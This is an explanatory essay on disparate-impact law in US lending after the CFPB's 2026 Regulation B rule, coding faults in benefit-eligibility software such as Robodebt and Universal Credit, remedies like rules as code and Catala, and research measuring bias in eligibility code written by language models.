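An American disadvantaged by a neutral rule would probably lose a constitutional challenge without proof that the rule was meant to discriminate. Helen Feeney, a Massachusetts civil servant, kept losing promotions to men with lower exam scores because the state gave veterans an absolute preference, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference because the legislature had not adopted it in order to harm women, even though it must have foreseen the effect. People in Feeney's position therefore need a statute that prohibits discriminatory effects as well as intent, and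 the government has been narrowing that group of statutes.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

For almost fifty years Regulation B stated that Congress had intended the effects test to apply to lending decisions. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, deleted that sentence and provides that the effects test does not apply under the Act. The commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only if they are "designed or applied" to favour or disadvantage people with a protected characteristic.

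Under the new text, a lender that refuses people with employment gaps still breaks the law if it does so because it wants fewer mothers among its customers, but not if it adopted the rule because a vendor's model found gaps predictive, even if it then refuses twice as many women as men. The law is less clear when a lender learns of the difference and keeps the rule. If courts apply the reasoning in *Feeney*, knowledge alone will not amount to intent. The CFPB declined industry groups' request to state that statistical imbalances alone never prove intentional discrimination, leaving the question to the courts.

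#### The argument for the rule

The argument starts with the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" sex, age and other listed traits. Where the Supreme Court has found an effects test in other laws, it has relied on additional wording about results. Under those laws, employers may not "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of race, and owners may not "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no such phrase. The CFPB compares it to a clause of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act that simply bans discrimination because of age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a plurality of the Court found an effects test in an adjacent clause, which mentions effects, but not in that ban.

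The statute's exceptions fit the same reading. They let a lender, for example, score age in a sound model or ask about marital status for limited purposes, which would otherwise be disparate treatment. None of them excuses a neutral practice, though Congress would have had reason to excuse some if it had thought neutral practices could break the law. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the 1977 wording, cited only committee reports, which Congress does not enact.

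The second argument is that an effects test can cause the discrimination it is meant to prevent. A lender that fears liability for unequal results has to examine its results by race and sex, and may then adjust its rules until the results are even. Justice Scalia wrote in 2009 that the employment version of the test placed "a racial thumb on the scales". The agency adds that because lenders cannot predict a model's effect on every group, they may hold back models that would widen access to credit. *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, supports the rule for similar reasons and describes it as particularly important as lenders turn to algorithmic underwriting.

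#### The reply

Opponents of the CFPB's proposed rule begin with the phrase "on the basis of" in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court had used the same phrase to explain the effects test in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the Act. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argue that the phrase therefore signals that disparate impact claims are available. The CFPB answers that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably. That answer is fair, and the phrase is too ordinary to be strong evidence for either side.

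A harder problem for the rule is *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act has an effects test. The ruling covered two sections of the Act, one of which contains the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The other, on home loans, forbids discrimination "because of" race, sex and other traits and does not mention effects, so it reads much like the credit statute. The CFPB says the Court barely explained its view of the home-loan section, which also contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without an effects test. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote to the rule that Congress added the exemption well after the ban.

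The statute's history also favours the opponents. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the rule object that the report came two years after Congress passed the ban, but Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976. In 1995 and 1997 Congress rejected bills that would have limited the statute to intentional discrimination. NCLC adds that the Justice Department and other federal regulators jointly accepted claims based on effects in 1994, and that no administration of either party had abandoned that view since.

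In fifty years, few federal appeals courts have ruled on whether the effects test applies to credit. The Ninth Circuit accepted the test in 1982 with little analysis of the statute's text. The Fifth Circuit did so in 1987, but the Supreme Court later vacated that judgment on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed, without deciding, that the test applied. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court could cite nine appeals courts that had ruled on the same question under the housing statute.

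The two sides also disagree about the test's practical effects. Opponents of the rule argue that intent is hard to prove, especially when a machine-learning model selects the variables and nobody chose one to cause harm. Some also noted that the proposed rule gave no example of a lender that had balanced its results by race to avoid a lawsuit. The agency replies that the ban on disparate treatment still covers proxies and pretexts, and that an effects test burdens developers whose models could extend credit to more people. These arguments don't settle what the statute means. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts decide that without deferring to either the 1977 or the 2026 interpretation.

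### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the community-investment group Rise Economy, and two firms that work on fair-lending analysis, BLDS and SolasAI, sued on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The complaint in NFHA (2026) accuses the CFPB of dismantling some of the statute's fundamental protections. The plaintiffs also argue that the public had too little time to comment on the proposal (32 days, including Thanksgiving) and that the cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and they dispute the acting director's authority. The agency cites the 64,500 comments as proof that people had enough time.

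Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders have to follow it for now. Judge Beryl Howell has scheduled written arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog expects the losing side to appeal and the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the agency, to make the final decision.

A second case began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, lists the plaintiffs as the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them.

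### Where an effects test still applies

The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and loans for home repairs, still has the effects test that the Supreme Court recognised in 2015. The Act prohibits discrimination by race and sex, among other traits, but not by age. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulation. Repeal would remove the department's instructions on how to prove a claim, but borrowers could still sue, because the Court found the test in the statute.

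The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many non-bank lenders, has also stopped bringing disparate impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Borrowers can still argue in court that the credit statute has an effects test, but they must now persuade a judge that the CFPB is wrong.

State law fills part of the gap for car loans, credit cards and private student loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections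 in lending and other fields.

Lenders have begun to challenge the state rules too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate impact rule, in force since late 2025. Its lawyers call the rule "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). They argue that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB has made the same constitutional argument, and if a court accepts it, other states' rules will also be at risk.

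Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin by benefits agencies and colleges that take federal money. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals have been able to sue under it only over intentional discrimination. Federal departments could still act against discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact, through their own regulations, but an executive order of April 2025 directed them to stop doing so wherever possible. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations that December. Other departments have their own Title VI regulations, so a state SNAP agency has to check the Agriculture Department's and a college has to check the Education Department's.

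Age has a separate rule. Under the government-wide regulations on the Age Discrimination Act, a funded programme may use a neutral factor that puts one age group at a disadvantage only if it has a "direct and substantial relationship" to the programme's normal operation or to an objective in a statute. An agency that accepted applications only through a smartphone app would have to justify that choice to older applicants under this test.

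### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a private student lender, agreed to pay $2.5 million to end an investigation by the Massachusetts attorney general. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the software in unusual detail.

Earnest's system had three stages. The first two included "knockout rules", fixed conditions for refusing an applicant automatically. The system then used a risk score to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. In the model for refinancing student loans, employees chose the variables and weights by hand, based on what they thought would predict default.

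One variable was the *cohort default rate*, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college to show how often its former students default on their loans. Suppose two nurses earn the same salary and have never missed a payment. If one went to a college with a default rate of 2 percent and the other to a college with 12 percent, the second nurse gets a lower score because more of that college's former students defaulted. The attorney general alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in approvals and in loan terms. Earnest had removed the variable from the refinancing model in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

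Earnest's software had a knockout rule that refused every non-citizen without a green card, the US permanent residence permit. Regulation B lets a lender consider immigration status when it needs to work out its rights to repayment. But the rule ran before applicants had submitted a full application, so the software refused them without considering whether they could repay. According to the attorney general, this created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin. The rule was separate from the scoring model, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it. It covered all three of Earnest's loan products and stayed in place until June 2023.

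The attorney general alleged that the company tested neither its models nor their individual inputs for disparate impact. An internal policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion met the fair-lending policy, but the officer allegedly never received a certificate.

Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model without a written policy on when to do so. They could, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some discussed their own biases in internal messages. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed its later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which the underwriters had influenced.

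Rejected applicants could not easily have discovered this from their letters. Earnest employees who refused a loan picked up to three reasons from a drop-down list. At various times the list lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, including the school default rate, so an employee whose real reason was missing chose another. The company later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that failed, an employee had to work out the software's reasons for refusing someone without being able to see them.

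The attorney general alleged that using the school default rate violated the federal credit statute and was an unfair practice under Massachusetts consumer protection law. If the state brought the complaint today, the CFPB's rule would weaken the federal claim but not the state one. The rule did not change the federal requirement to give accurate reasons for a refusal, so the allegations about the letters would stand under both laws.

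Earnest accepted duties that other lenders could follow. It must test its scoring models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results, with similar details for each knockout rule, including its thresholds. For every application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used the prediction and, if it made the loan, whether the borrower repaid. It may no longer use school default rates or school rankings, or refuse people automatically for lacking a green card. It must also use interpretable models and be able to check every reason it gives in a refusal letter.

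### Examining a suspect variable

School default rates may well predict default, and the attorney general did not allege otherwise. A team that finds such a variable in its own model has to weigh its predictive value against the disadvantage it causes a protected group.

The team should first find out how much the variable improves predictions once the other inputs are in the model. A school's default rate may predict repayment mainly because it tracks graduates' incomes, which the lender already knows or can ask for. The lender has repayment histories only for people who got a loan, so if the software has refused most applicants from certain colleges for years, there will be little evidence on whether it was right to do so.

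The team then needs to know which groups the variable puts at a disadvantage. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, so analysts estimate these from names and addresses. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm in the 2026 rule that they could keep using such estimates to check their compliance. The CFPB neither confirmed nor forbade the practice, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

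The team still needs to find out what would be lost by using a substitute. It can rerun the model on old loans without the variable, and again with a replacement, keeping the number of approvals the same. The figures below are invented. They cover 10,000 past borrowers, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, and each version of the model approves 7,800 of them.

| Version of the model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Defaults among those approved |
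|---|---|---|---|
| With the school default rate | 6,560 (82%) | 1,240 (62%) | 234 |
| Without it | 6,440 (80.5%) | 1,360 (68%) | 273 |
| With loan payments as a share of income instead | 6,480 (81%) | 1,320 (66%) | 242 |

Deleting the variable leads to 39 more defaults. If the lender loses an average of $8,000 on each, the total is $312,000, or $40 per loan. The replacement leads to 8 more defaults, about $8 per loan, and approves 80 more people from group B. A difference of eight defaults could be due to chance, so the team should repeat the comparison on another year's loans before relying on it.

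Whether a lender must make the switch depends on which law applies. The old Regulation B commentary let a lender keep a harmful practice only if its business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, but did not specify how much worse a substitute could be. A lender would struggle to defend keeping the school default rate if switching cost $8 a loan, but could win or lose if it cost $40. Under the new federal text, the lender can keep the variable if nobody chose it to disadvantage group B, but a state with its own effects test may still require the change.

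Replacing a variable can also carry legal risk, if the CFPB is right that adjusting rules to even out results by race is itself discrimination. The risk is lower when the substitute treats every applicant alike and itself predicts repayment, as the share of income does here. A lender that changes a variable should therefore record the evidence on repayment and the results for each group. A lender that keeps a variable needs the same record in case someone later alleges that it chose the variable as a proxy.

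## Turning a written eligibility rule into code

A program can apply a legitimate criterion incorrectly. The heating-grant statute names both income and age, but a programmer can code them in a way that refuses people the statute covers. The usual mistakes are putting the conditions in the wrong order and miscalculating monthly income, and a list of the program's variables does not show either one.

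### Three faults in the heating-grant program

Suppose a programmer puts the income test ahead of the exemption for state pensioners:

```
if monthly_income > 1500:                      refuse
else if age >= 67 and lives_on_state_pension:  approve
else:                                          approve
```

A 70-year-old pensioner with 1,600 a month fails the income test on the first line, before the program checks her age. Someone searching the code will find the exemption on the second line, but it has no effect because everyone who reaches it has already passed the income test. Spain's BOSCO program, which decides who gets a discount on electricity bills, had this error.

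The next fault concerns averaging. The tax office holds yearly totals, so the programmer divides by twelve:

```
monthly_income = annual_income / 12
```

Someone who earns 3,600 a month from January to June and nothing from July to December has an annual income of 21,600, or an average of 1,800 a month. The program refuses the grant in all twelve months, including the six without any income. The error can also favour the applicant. A person who earns 2,400 a month for half the year and then nothing averages 1,200 and gets the grant all year, though the statute allows it for only six months. The formula is exact for people on a steady wage, so testing it only on steady earners will never expose the error.

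A programmer who avoids averaging may instead add up whatever arrives during each period:

```
monthly_income = sum(payments_received_in_period)
```

Suppose an employer pays a worker 1,200 on the last working day of each month. The agency counts income received from 31 May to 29 June, and 30 June is a Saturday. The May wage arrives on 31 May and the June wage on 29 June, so the program counts 2,400 and refuses the grant to someone who has never earned more than 1,200 a month.

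Averaging income over the year would fix this pay-date problem but bring back the averaging problem. If a statute refers to "monthly income" without defining it, the agency decides whether to average, and each choice harms different people.

### Robodebt

People on Australian social security report their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit shrinks once those earnings pass a set amount. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme the public later named Robodebt, the government checked these reports against tax-office records. When a difference went unexplained, it calculated some debts from averaged tax-office income, according to the agency now called Services Australia.

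The royal commission that investigated the scheme described the method in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Staff or software divided the income an employer had declared evenly over the fortnights under review, often using whatever employment dates the employer had given. If the average for a fortnight exceeded what a person could earn without losing benefit, the agency assumed an overpayment and raised a debt. It did the same when the person did not reply to its request for an explanation.

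Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no earnings in those thirteen fortnights. If her employer's record covered the whole tax year, the calculation spread her pay over 26 fortnights at 1,000 dollars each, so she appeared to have 13,000 dollars in unreported earnings. To clear herself, she had to find payslips that could be several years old.

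People with intermittent work were at risk. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This was unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

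In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato. A Senate committee report reposted by barnoldlaw (2022) records that Justice Davies ruled, with both sides' consent, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In the class action that followed, the government admitted it had no proper legal basis for such debts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully demanded at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. It had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

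The royal commission called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Some of those affected went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily (2026). In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement, after evidence from the commission had reopened the first one. About 125,000 registered claimants will share 475 million dollars (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). The scheme cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars in total, according to The New Daily.

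### Universal Credit and the early payday

The English Court of Appeal considered the pay-date fault in a case about Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. The regulations divide each claim into monthly assessment periods, starting on the date of the claim. Earned income is based on "the actual amounts received in that period", which employers report electronically to the tax authority. The software applied this wording literally and added up the wages received in each period.

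Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month. She claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the next-to-last day of the following one. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When that was before the last day of the month, one period included two wages and the next included none.

The two periods did not cancel out. Working parents could earn a certain amount each month, the *work allowance*, before their benefit began to fall. In 2018 it was £192 for claimants like Johnson who also received help with housing costs. The benefit then fell by 63 pence for each further pound:

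```
deduction = 0.63 * (wages - 192)     # never below zero
```

When one wage fell in each period, Johnson lost £176.40 a month, or £352.80 over two months. When both wages fell in the first period, the deduction was £473.76. The shift cost her £120.96 each time, because the second period had no wage to set the allowance against. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) includes a calendar for a claimant with these dates, in which four periods of 2018 contained no wage, three contained two, and five contained one. Four lost allowances come to about £484, close to Johnson's estimate of £500 a year. The heating-grant program would have refused someone with a wage of 1,200 in the three periods with two wages.

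Three other single mothers joined the case. Claire Woods received £64 in one month and more than £1,000 in others. She gave up on a career in the health service, which paid on the last working day of the month, and took a secretarial job at a livestock auction whose owners agreed to pay her in the first week. Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and had to use food banks.

A lower court ruled in 2019 that the department had misread its own regulation, because income "based on" the amounts received could be adjusted when a wage belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the software had applied the regulation correctly. Under the lower court's reading, officials would have had to decide which month every bonus, advance and lump sum belonged to, but Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation.

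The claimants won on a different ground. The court held that the minister's refusal to add an exception for early paydays was irrational, a finding that English judges rarely make. The problem was predictable years ahead, affected many tens of thousands of people, possibly 85,000, and served none of the benefit's aims. It also discouraged work, because claimants without jobs had steadier incomes.

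The department argued that any system needs clear-cut rules and that changing this one would be expensive. One official estimated that a second calculator would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the cost at £7.35 million or more. The department said that handling each case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose was unconvinced. She reasoned that the dates of weekends and bank holidays are known, so the program could check whether a claimant's payday coincided with the end of the period and move the second of two similar payments into the next one. Officials had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer".

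The court found no sign that anyone had warned the minister about wages being paid early when the department designed the benefit. But officials had noticed the same calendar problem in the department's own payments. At a workshop in January 2012, they estimated that weekends and bank holidays would affect 30 million of these payments a year, and they planned to pay those early, "much like in work". The tax authority had told employers to report the contractual payday even when they paid early, which would have protected some claimants if every employer had done so.

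The claimants had also alleged discrimination. The government replied that women were no more likely than men to have an unlucky combination of dates, and the court did not decide the point. An error in measuring income can seriously harm people without affecting a protected group more than others, and those people then have to rely on general rules against irrational government decisions.

Since 16 November 2020 the department has been able to move one of two monthly wages into another period. Osborne explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that staff do this by hand and depend largely on claimants to report the problem. The power covers only people paid monthly. Someone paid every four weeks has thirteen paydays a year, so at least one monthly period will contain two. For earlier periods, the Upper Tribunal ruled in *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) that the department could not rely on the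 old calculation in the case of a hospital records assistant it had refused any benefit in four periods of 2020. The department had to decide her claims again on a lawful basis.

### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa pays the Social Relief of Distress grant, now 370 rand a month, to adults of working age with "insufficient means". The regulations define this as receiving no income or financial support, and set a limit of 624 rand a month. They did not define income. The social security agency asks applicants' banks how much money came in during the month, which amounts to this:

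```
income = sum(deposits_this_month)
if income > 624:  refuse
```

If a woman's sister sends her 700 rand for a relative's funeral, the program counts it as income. It also counts loans and money held for someone else. The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which challenged the system, said it could also count the same money twice when one member of a household passed it to another. The agency also checks government databases, which can still list people as employees or students after they have left their jobs or studies.

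The applicants cited a 2021 report that put the wrongful refusal rate at about 35 percent, or 4.5 million of 13 million entitled people. This is a rough guide to the scale of the problem, because the estimate predates the present regulations and was inferred from the age of the unemployment data, not from a check of individual cases. The government did not dispute that the databases were unreliable.

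In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. He declared that the bank and database checks, the requirement to apply online and the ban on new evidence in appeals were unconstitutional. He concluded that the government had kept the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

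The National Treasury defends the check as the most reliable proof of means available for a grant on this scale. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government's lawyers conceded at the appeal hearing that outdated records could wrongly exclude people. But they said that applicants could appeal and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". The applicants' lawyer answered that a government short of money should narrow the criteria openly instead of relying on faulty checks.

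Judge Twala's definition is much harder to program than the one it replaces. A bank record shows the amount and date of a deposit but not whether the recipient had a legal right to the money, and a street trader's takings may look the same as a gift. The agency would have to ask people and consider their evidence. Some people whom the old rule was meant to exclude would also qualify, such as a man whose brother gives him 2,000 rand every month out of kindness, because those gifts aren't income under the ruling. The Treasury estimated that the narrower definition could raise the cost of the grant by up to 60 billion rand a year.

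The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The appeal has suspended the High Court's order. Six banks have contracts to run the means tests until the end of July 2027 (Daily Maverick, 2026). About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

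### Wrong figures in the US student-aid formula

In the 2024–25 award year, the US Department of Education introduced a new formula for student aid. It gives each applicant a number called the Student Aid Index, and a lower index means more aid. The formula excludes part of a family's income to cover basic living costs. Congress wrote the protected amounts into the FAFSA Simplification Act and told the department to raise them with inflation.

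The department first used the amounts printed in the Act without adjusting them for inflation. Suppose a family earns $60,000 and the protected amount is $40,000, so the formula counts $20,000. If prices have risen by 15 percent, the protected amount should be $46,000 and the formula should count only $14,000. The department corrected the tables in January 2024, which gave students about $1.8 billion more in aid, but colleges had to wait until March for applicants' records.

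A second error came to light that month. The department's system had left some asset fields out of the calculation for dependent students who had reported assets. As a result, about 200,000 records had an index that was too low, which made families look poorer than they were. The department also had to deal with incorrect tax data in other records.

A hard-coded figure can thus be wrong even if the programmer copied it correctly. The 1500 in the heating-grant program would need the same attention if the statute linked the limit to prices. In South Africa, the software has the current limit of 624 rand, but the rule itself is out of date, because the limit has not changed since 2022 while the official food poverty line has risen.

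### Linking each line to its legal source

One remedy is to note the legal source beside every line of code. In the heating-grant program the notes could look like this, with invented section numbers:

```
# Heating Grant Act, section 2: limit of 1,500
# Heating Grant Act, section 3: pensioners exempt from section 2
if age >= 67 and lives_on_state_pension:  approve
else if monthly_income <= 1500:           approve
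else:                                     refuse

# SOURCE: none found
monthly_income = annual_income / 12
```

Robodebt's code divided a year's pay into fortnights, and the government eventually admitted that no law supported this. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) refers to the failure of ministers and public servants to find out that the scheme was unlawful. Requiring a legal source for every line of code before it went live would have put the question of legality to a lawyer at the start, though someone would still have had to act on the answer. Many of the 900 incorrect rules that Citron described in Colorado would have failed the same check, including the one that denied Medicaid to pregnant women.

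The method would not have caught the pay-date fault, because the Universal Credit program had a source in the regulations, as did South Africa's bank check. The student-aid tables came from the Act, and the mistake was to overlook another provision that changed them. A note should therefore name the provisions that modify a rule as well as the one that states it, as the note for section 3 does above.

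### Test cases written by policy staff

Policy staff can invent a set of applicants and work out by hand, from the law, what each should receive. Programmers then run these cases through the software. The table shows this test for the three faulty versions of the heating-grant program.

| Applicant | Correct result | Income test first | Yearly average | Wages by date received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
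| Aged 40, steady 1,400 a month | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Aged 40, steady 1,600 a month | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Aged 70, state pension of 1,600 | Approve | **Refuse** | Approve | Approve |
| Aged 40, 3,600 a month until June, tested in September | Approve | Approve | **Refuse** | Approve |
| Aged 40, 1,200 a month, two wages in the period | Approve | Approve | Approve | **Refuse** |

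All three programs pass the two ordinary cases. They would also pass boundary tests at 1,499, 1,500 and 1,501 on 40-year-olds with one steady wage in each period. Each fault appears only when somebody thinks to test the kind of person it affects, and people who have worked with claimants are more likely than programmers to think of that person.

After *Johnson*, the British department gave its staff an example that would make a good test. Ranjeet's period runs from the 28th of each month to the 27th of the next, and his employer pays him on the 28th. Because 28 December 2020 is a public holiday, his December wage arrives on the 24th. The program should count that wage in the period that starts on the 28th. If someone had written that case in 2012 and run it through the program, it would have revealed the fault before the first claim.

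Tests miss errors that come from a misunderstanding the testers share with the programmer. If policy staff had worked out their student-aid cases with the same unadjusted tables, the program would have passed every one. It helps if the person who works out the answers has not seen the specification. The cases can be rerun whenever the code changes, including on code that a language model has drafted.

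### Rules published as code

Some governments publish their rules in a form that a computer can run, which is called *rules as code*. France has developed OpenFisca, an open-source platform for tax and benefit rules, since 2011. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales published a regulation on charity raffles and other community gaming as both text and code. In 2018 officials in New Zealand tried a more ambitious version, in which policy staff, lawyers and programmers drafted the rules together. Such a team can notice that "monthly income" is undefined while the law is still easy to change.

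Publication lets outsiders check an agency's work, but it helps little if the agency runs a different program from the one it published. The department published the student-aid formula as tables and worksheets, not as code. Student-aid specialists could see that the protected amounts were out of date, and the department fixed them before it sent colleges any results. The specialists could not inspect the processing system in the same way, and its missing asset fields went unnoticed until records had gone out.

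Publicity does not guarantee a correction either. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, but the government continued it until November 2019. The published code may also gain more authority than it should. If it conflicts with the statute, a court will apply the statute, but a claimant who relies on an official online calculator may never learn of the conflict.

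### Catala

Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later. Ordinary programs run from top to bottom, so the programmer has to rearrange the law to make the exceptions come first. Researchers at the French institute Inria and their colleagues designed Catala, a programming language first described in 2021, to avoid this. The heating grant would look roughly like this in Catala:

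```
definition approved equals monthly_income <= 1500

exception definition approved
  under condition age >= 67 and lives_on_state_pension
  consequence equals true
```

The word `exception` makes the second definition override the first, in whichever order they appear. If the programmer swaps them, the pensioner with 1,600 still gets her grant. Catala also puts each article of the law directly above the code that applies it, so that a lawyer and a programmer can go through the two together.

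Suppose parliament adds that nobody in a state-funded care home can receive the grant. A 70-year-old pensioner in such a home then falls under two exceptions with opposite results. An ordinary program follows whichever comes first in the code, and nobody notices that the law is unclear. Catala stops with an error, and someone has to find out which exception parliament meant to take priority.

The designers tested the language on French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. Researchers have since added a check for calculations with dates, which legal texts often leave vague. One month after 31 January could be 28 February or 1 March, and entitlement may depend on which date is used. The drafters of Universal Credit settled this question in the regulations, including the day on which a February period starts in a leap year.

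Catala would have prevented the fault in the order of conditions, but not the other two. In the code above, `monthly_income` is an input, and the language cannot check whether someone averaged it or counted two wages. Agencies that adopt Catala also need lawyers who are willing to read code.

### Terms that need judgement

Legislators sometimes leave a term open on purpose. Under South Africa's 2022 regulations, an applicant for the Social Relief of Distress grant must not "unreasonably refuse" work or education. None of the four remedies can turn that requirement into a calculation. A link to the source leads to the word "unreasonably", and a test case can only record one official's opinion of one refusal. In published code or in Catala, a person still has to decide whether a refusal was unreasonable and enter the answer.

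The program can still handle it honestly. It can send the case to a caseworker, store the answer and the reasons, and apply the rest of the rule. The risk is that a programmer under pressure to automate everything writes a substitute:

```
if job_offers_refused >= 2:  refuse
```

No legislature set the threshold of two in this line, though it looks as definite as the income limit. The line would refuse a mother who turned down two night shifts because she had no one to look after her children.

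## Eligibility code written by language models

A language model can invent a condition as easily as the programmer who wrote `job_offers_refused >= 2`. Since 2023 researchers have tested for this by giving models short programming tasks about people and checking whether the code treats applicants differently by sex, age, race or other traits. Every model they tested wrote some code that did so. Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none was given a statute to work from.

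### Where the extra condition comes from

Suppose a programmer asks a model to complete this function:

```
class Person:
    household_income: int
    number_of_children: int
    gender: str               # male, female, non-binary
    age: int
    employment_status: str    # employed, retired, unemployed, student

    def qualifies_for_childcare_aid(self) -> bool:
        """Return True if this person should receive childcare aid."""
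```

The request contains no income limit and no other condition. The model has to make up a rule from the field names and from whatever it has learned about childcare aid. It might write this (the example is invented):

```
return (self.household_income < 30000
        and self.number_of_children > 0
        and self.gender == "female"
        and self.employment_status == "employed")
```

The third condition excludes every father, as the Social Security Act once excluded Stephen Wiesenfeld. The fourth excludes a mother who is studying. Some real childcare schemes require parents to work, so whether the fourth condition is correct depends on the scheme's statute, which the prompt did not include.

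The list of fields in a prompt can contribute to bias in the generated code. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write functions that assess credit risk from nine facts about a borrower, including age, sex, job and savings. They collected 100 functions for each wording of the prompt. When the prompt required all nine facts, a borrower's sex made a substantial difference in 62 functions. The number fell to 21 when the prompt let the model pick the facts it considered essential, and to 1 when the prompt first asked what a credit assessment needs and then showed the list.

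However, models use some of the fields they are given far more than others. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) added an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number to each task as useless fields. In programs that train a scoring model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used 11 percent of the useless fields but 89 percent of the sensitive ones, such as race and sex. It had evidently learned to associate those traits with the outcome. Such associations can lead to functions like one that ChatGPT wrote in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which decided whether someone was poor by looking only at their age.

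### The Code Bias Score

Huang and colleagues run paired tests on each piece of code before anyone uses it. The *Code Bias Score* is the share of programs that fail:

score = biased programs ÷ programs that run × 100

Suppose a model writes five programs that decide who gets childcare aid, in a task where income and number of children count as relevant and the other fields as sensitive.

| Program | Fields in its conditions | Result |
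|---|---|---|
| A | Income, children | Unbiased |
| B | Income, children, gender | Biased |
| C | Income, children, employment status | Biased |
| D | Income, gender, age | Biased |
| E | Crashes | Left out |

Three of the four programs that run are biased, so the score is 75 percent. The score for gender alone is 50 percent, and the scores for age and employment status are 25 percent each. The three separate scores add up to more than 75 percent because program D counts under both gender and age.

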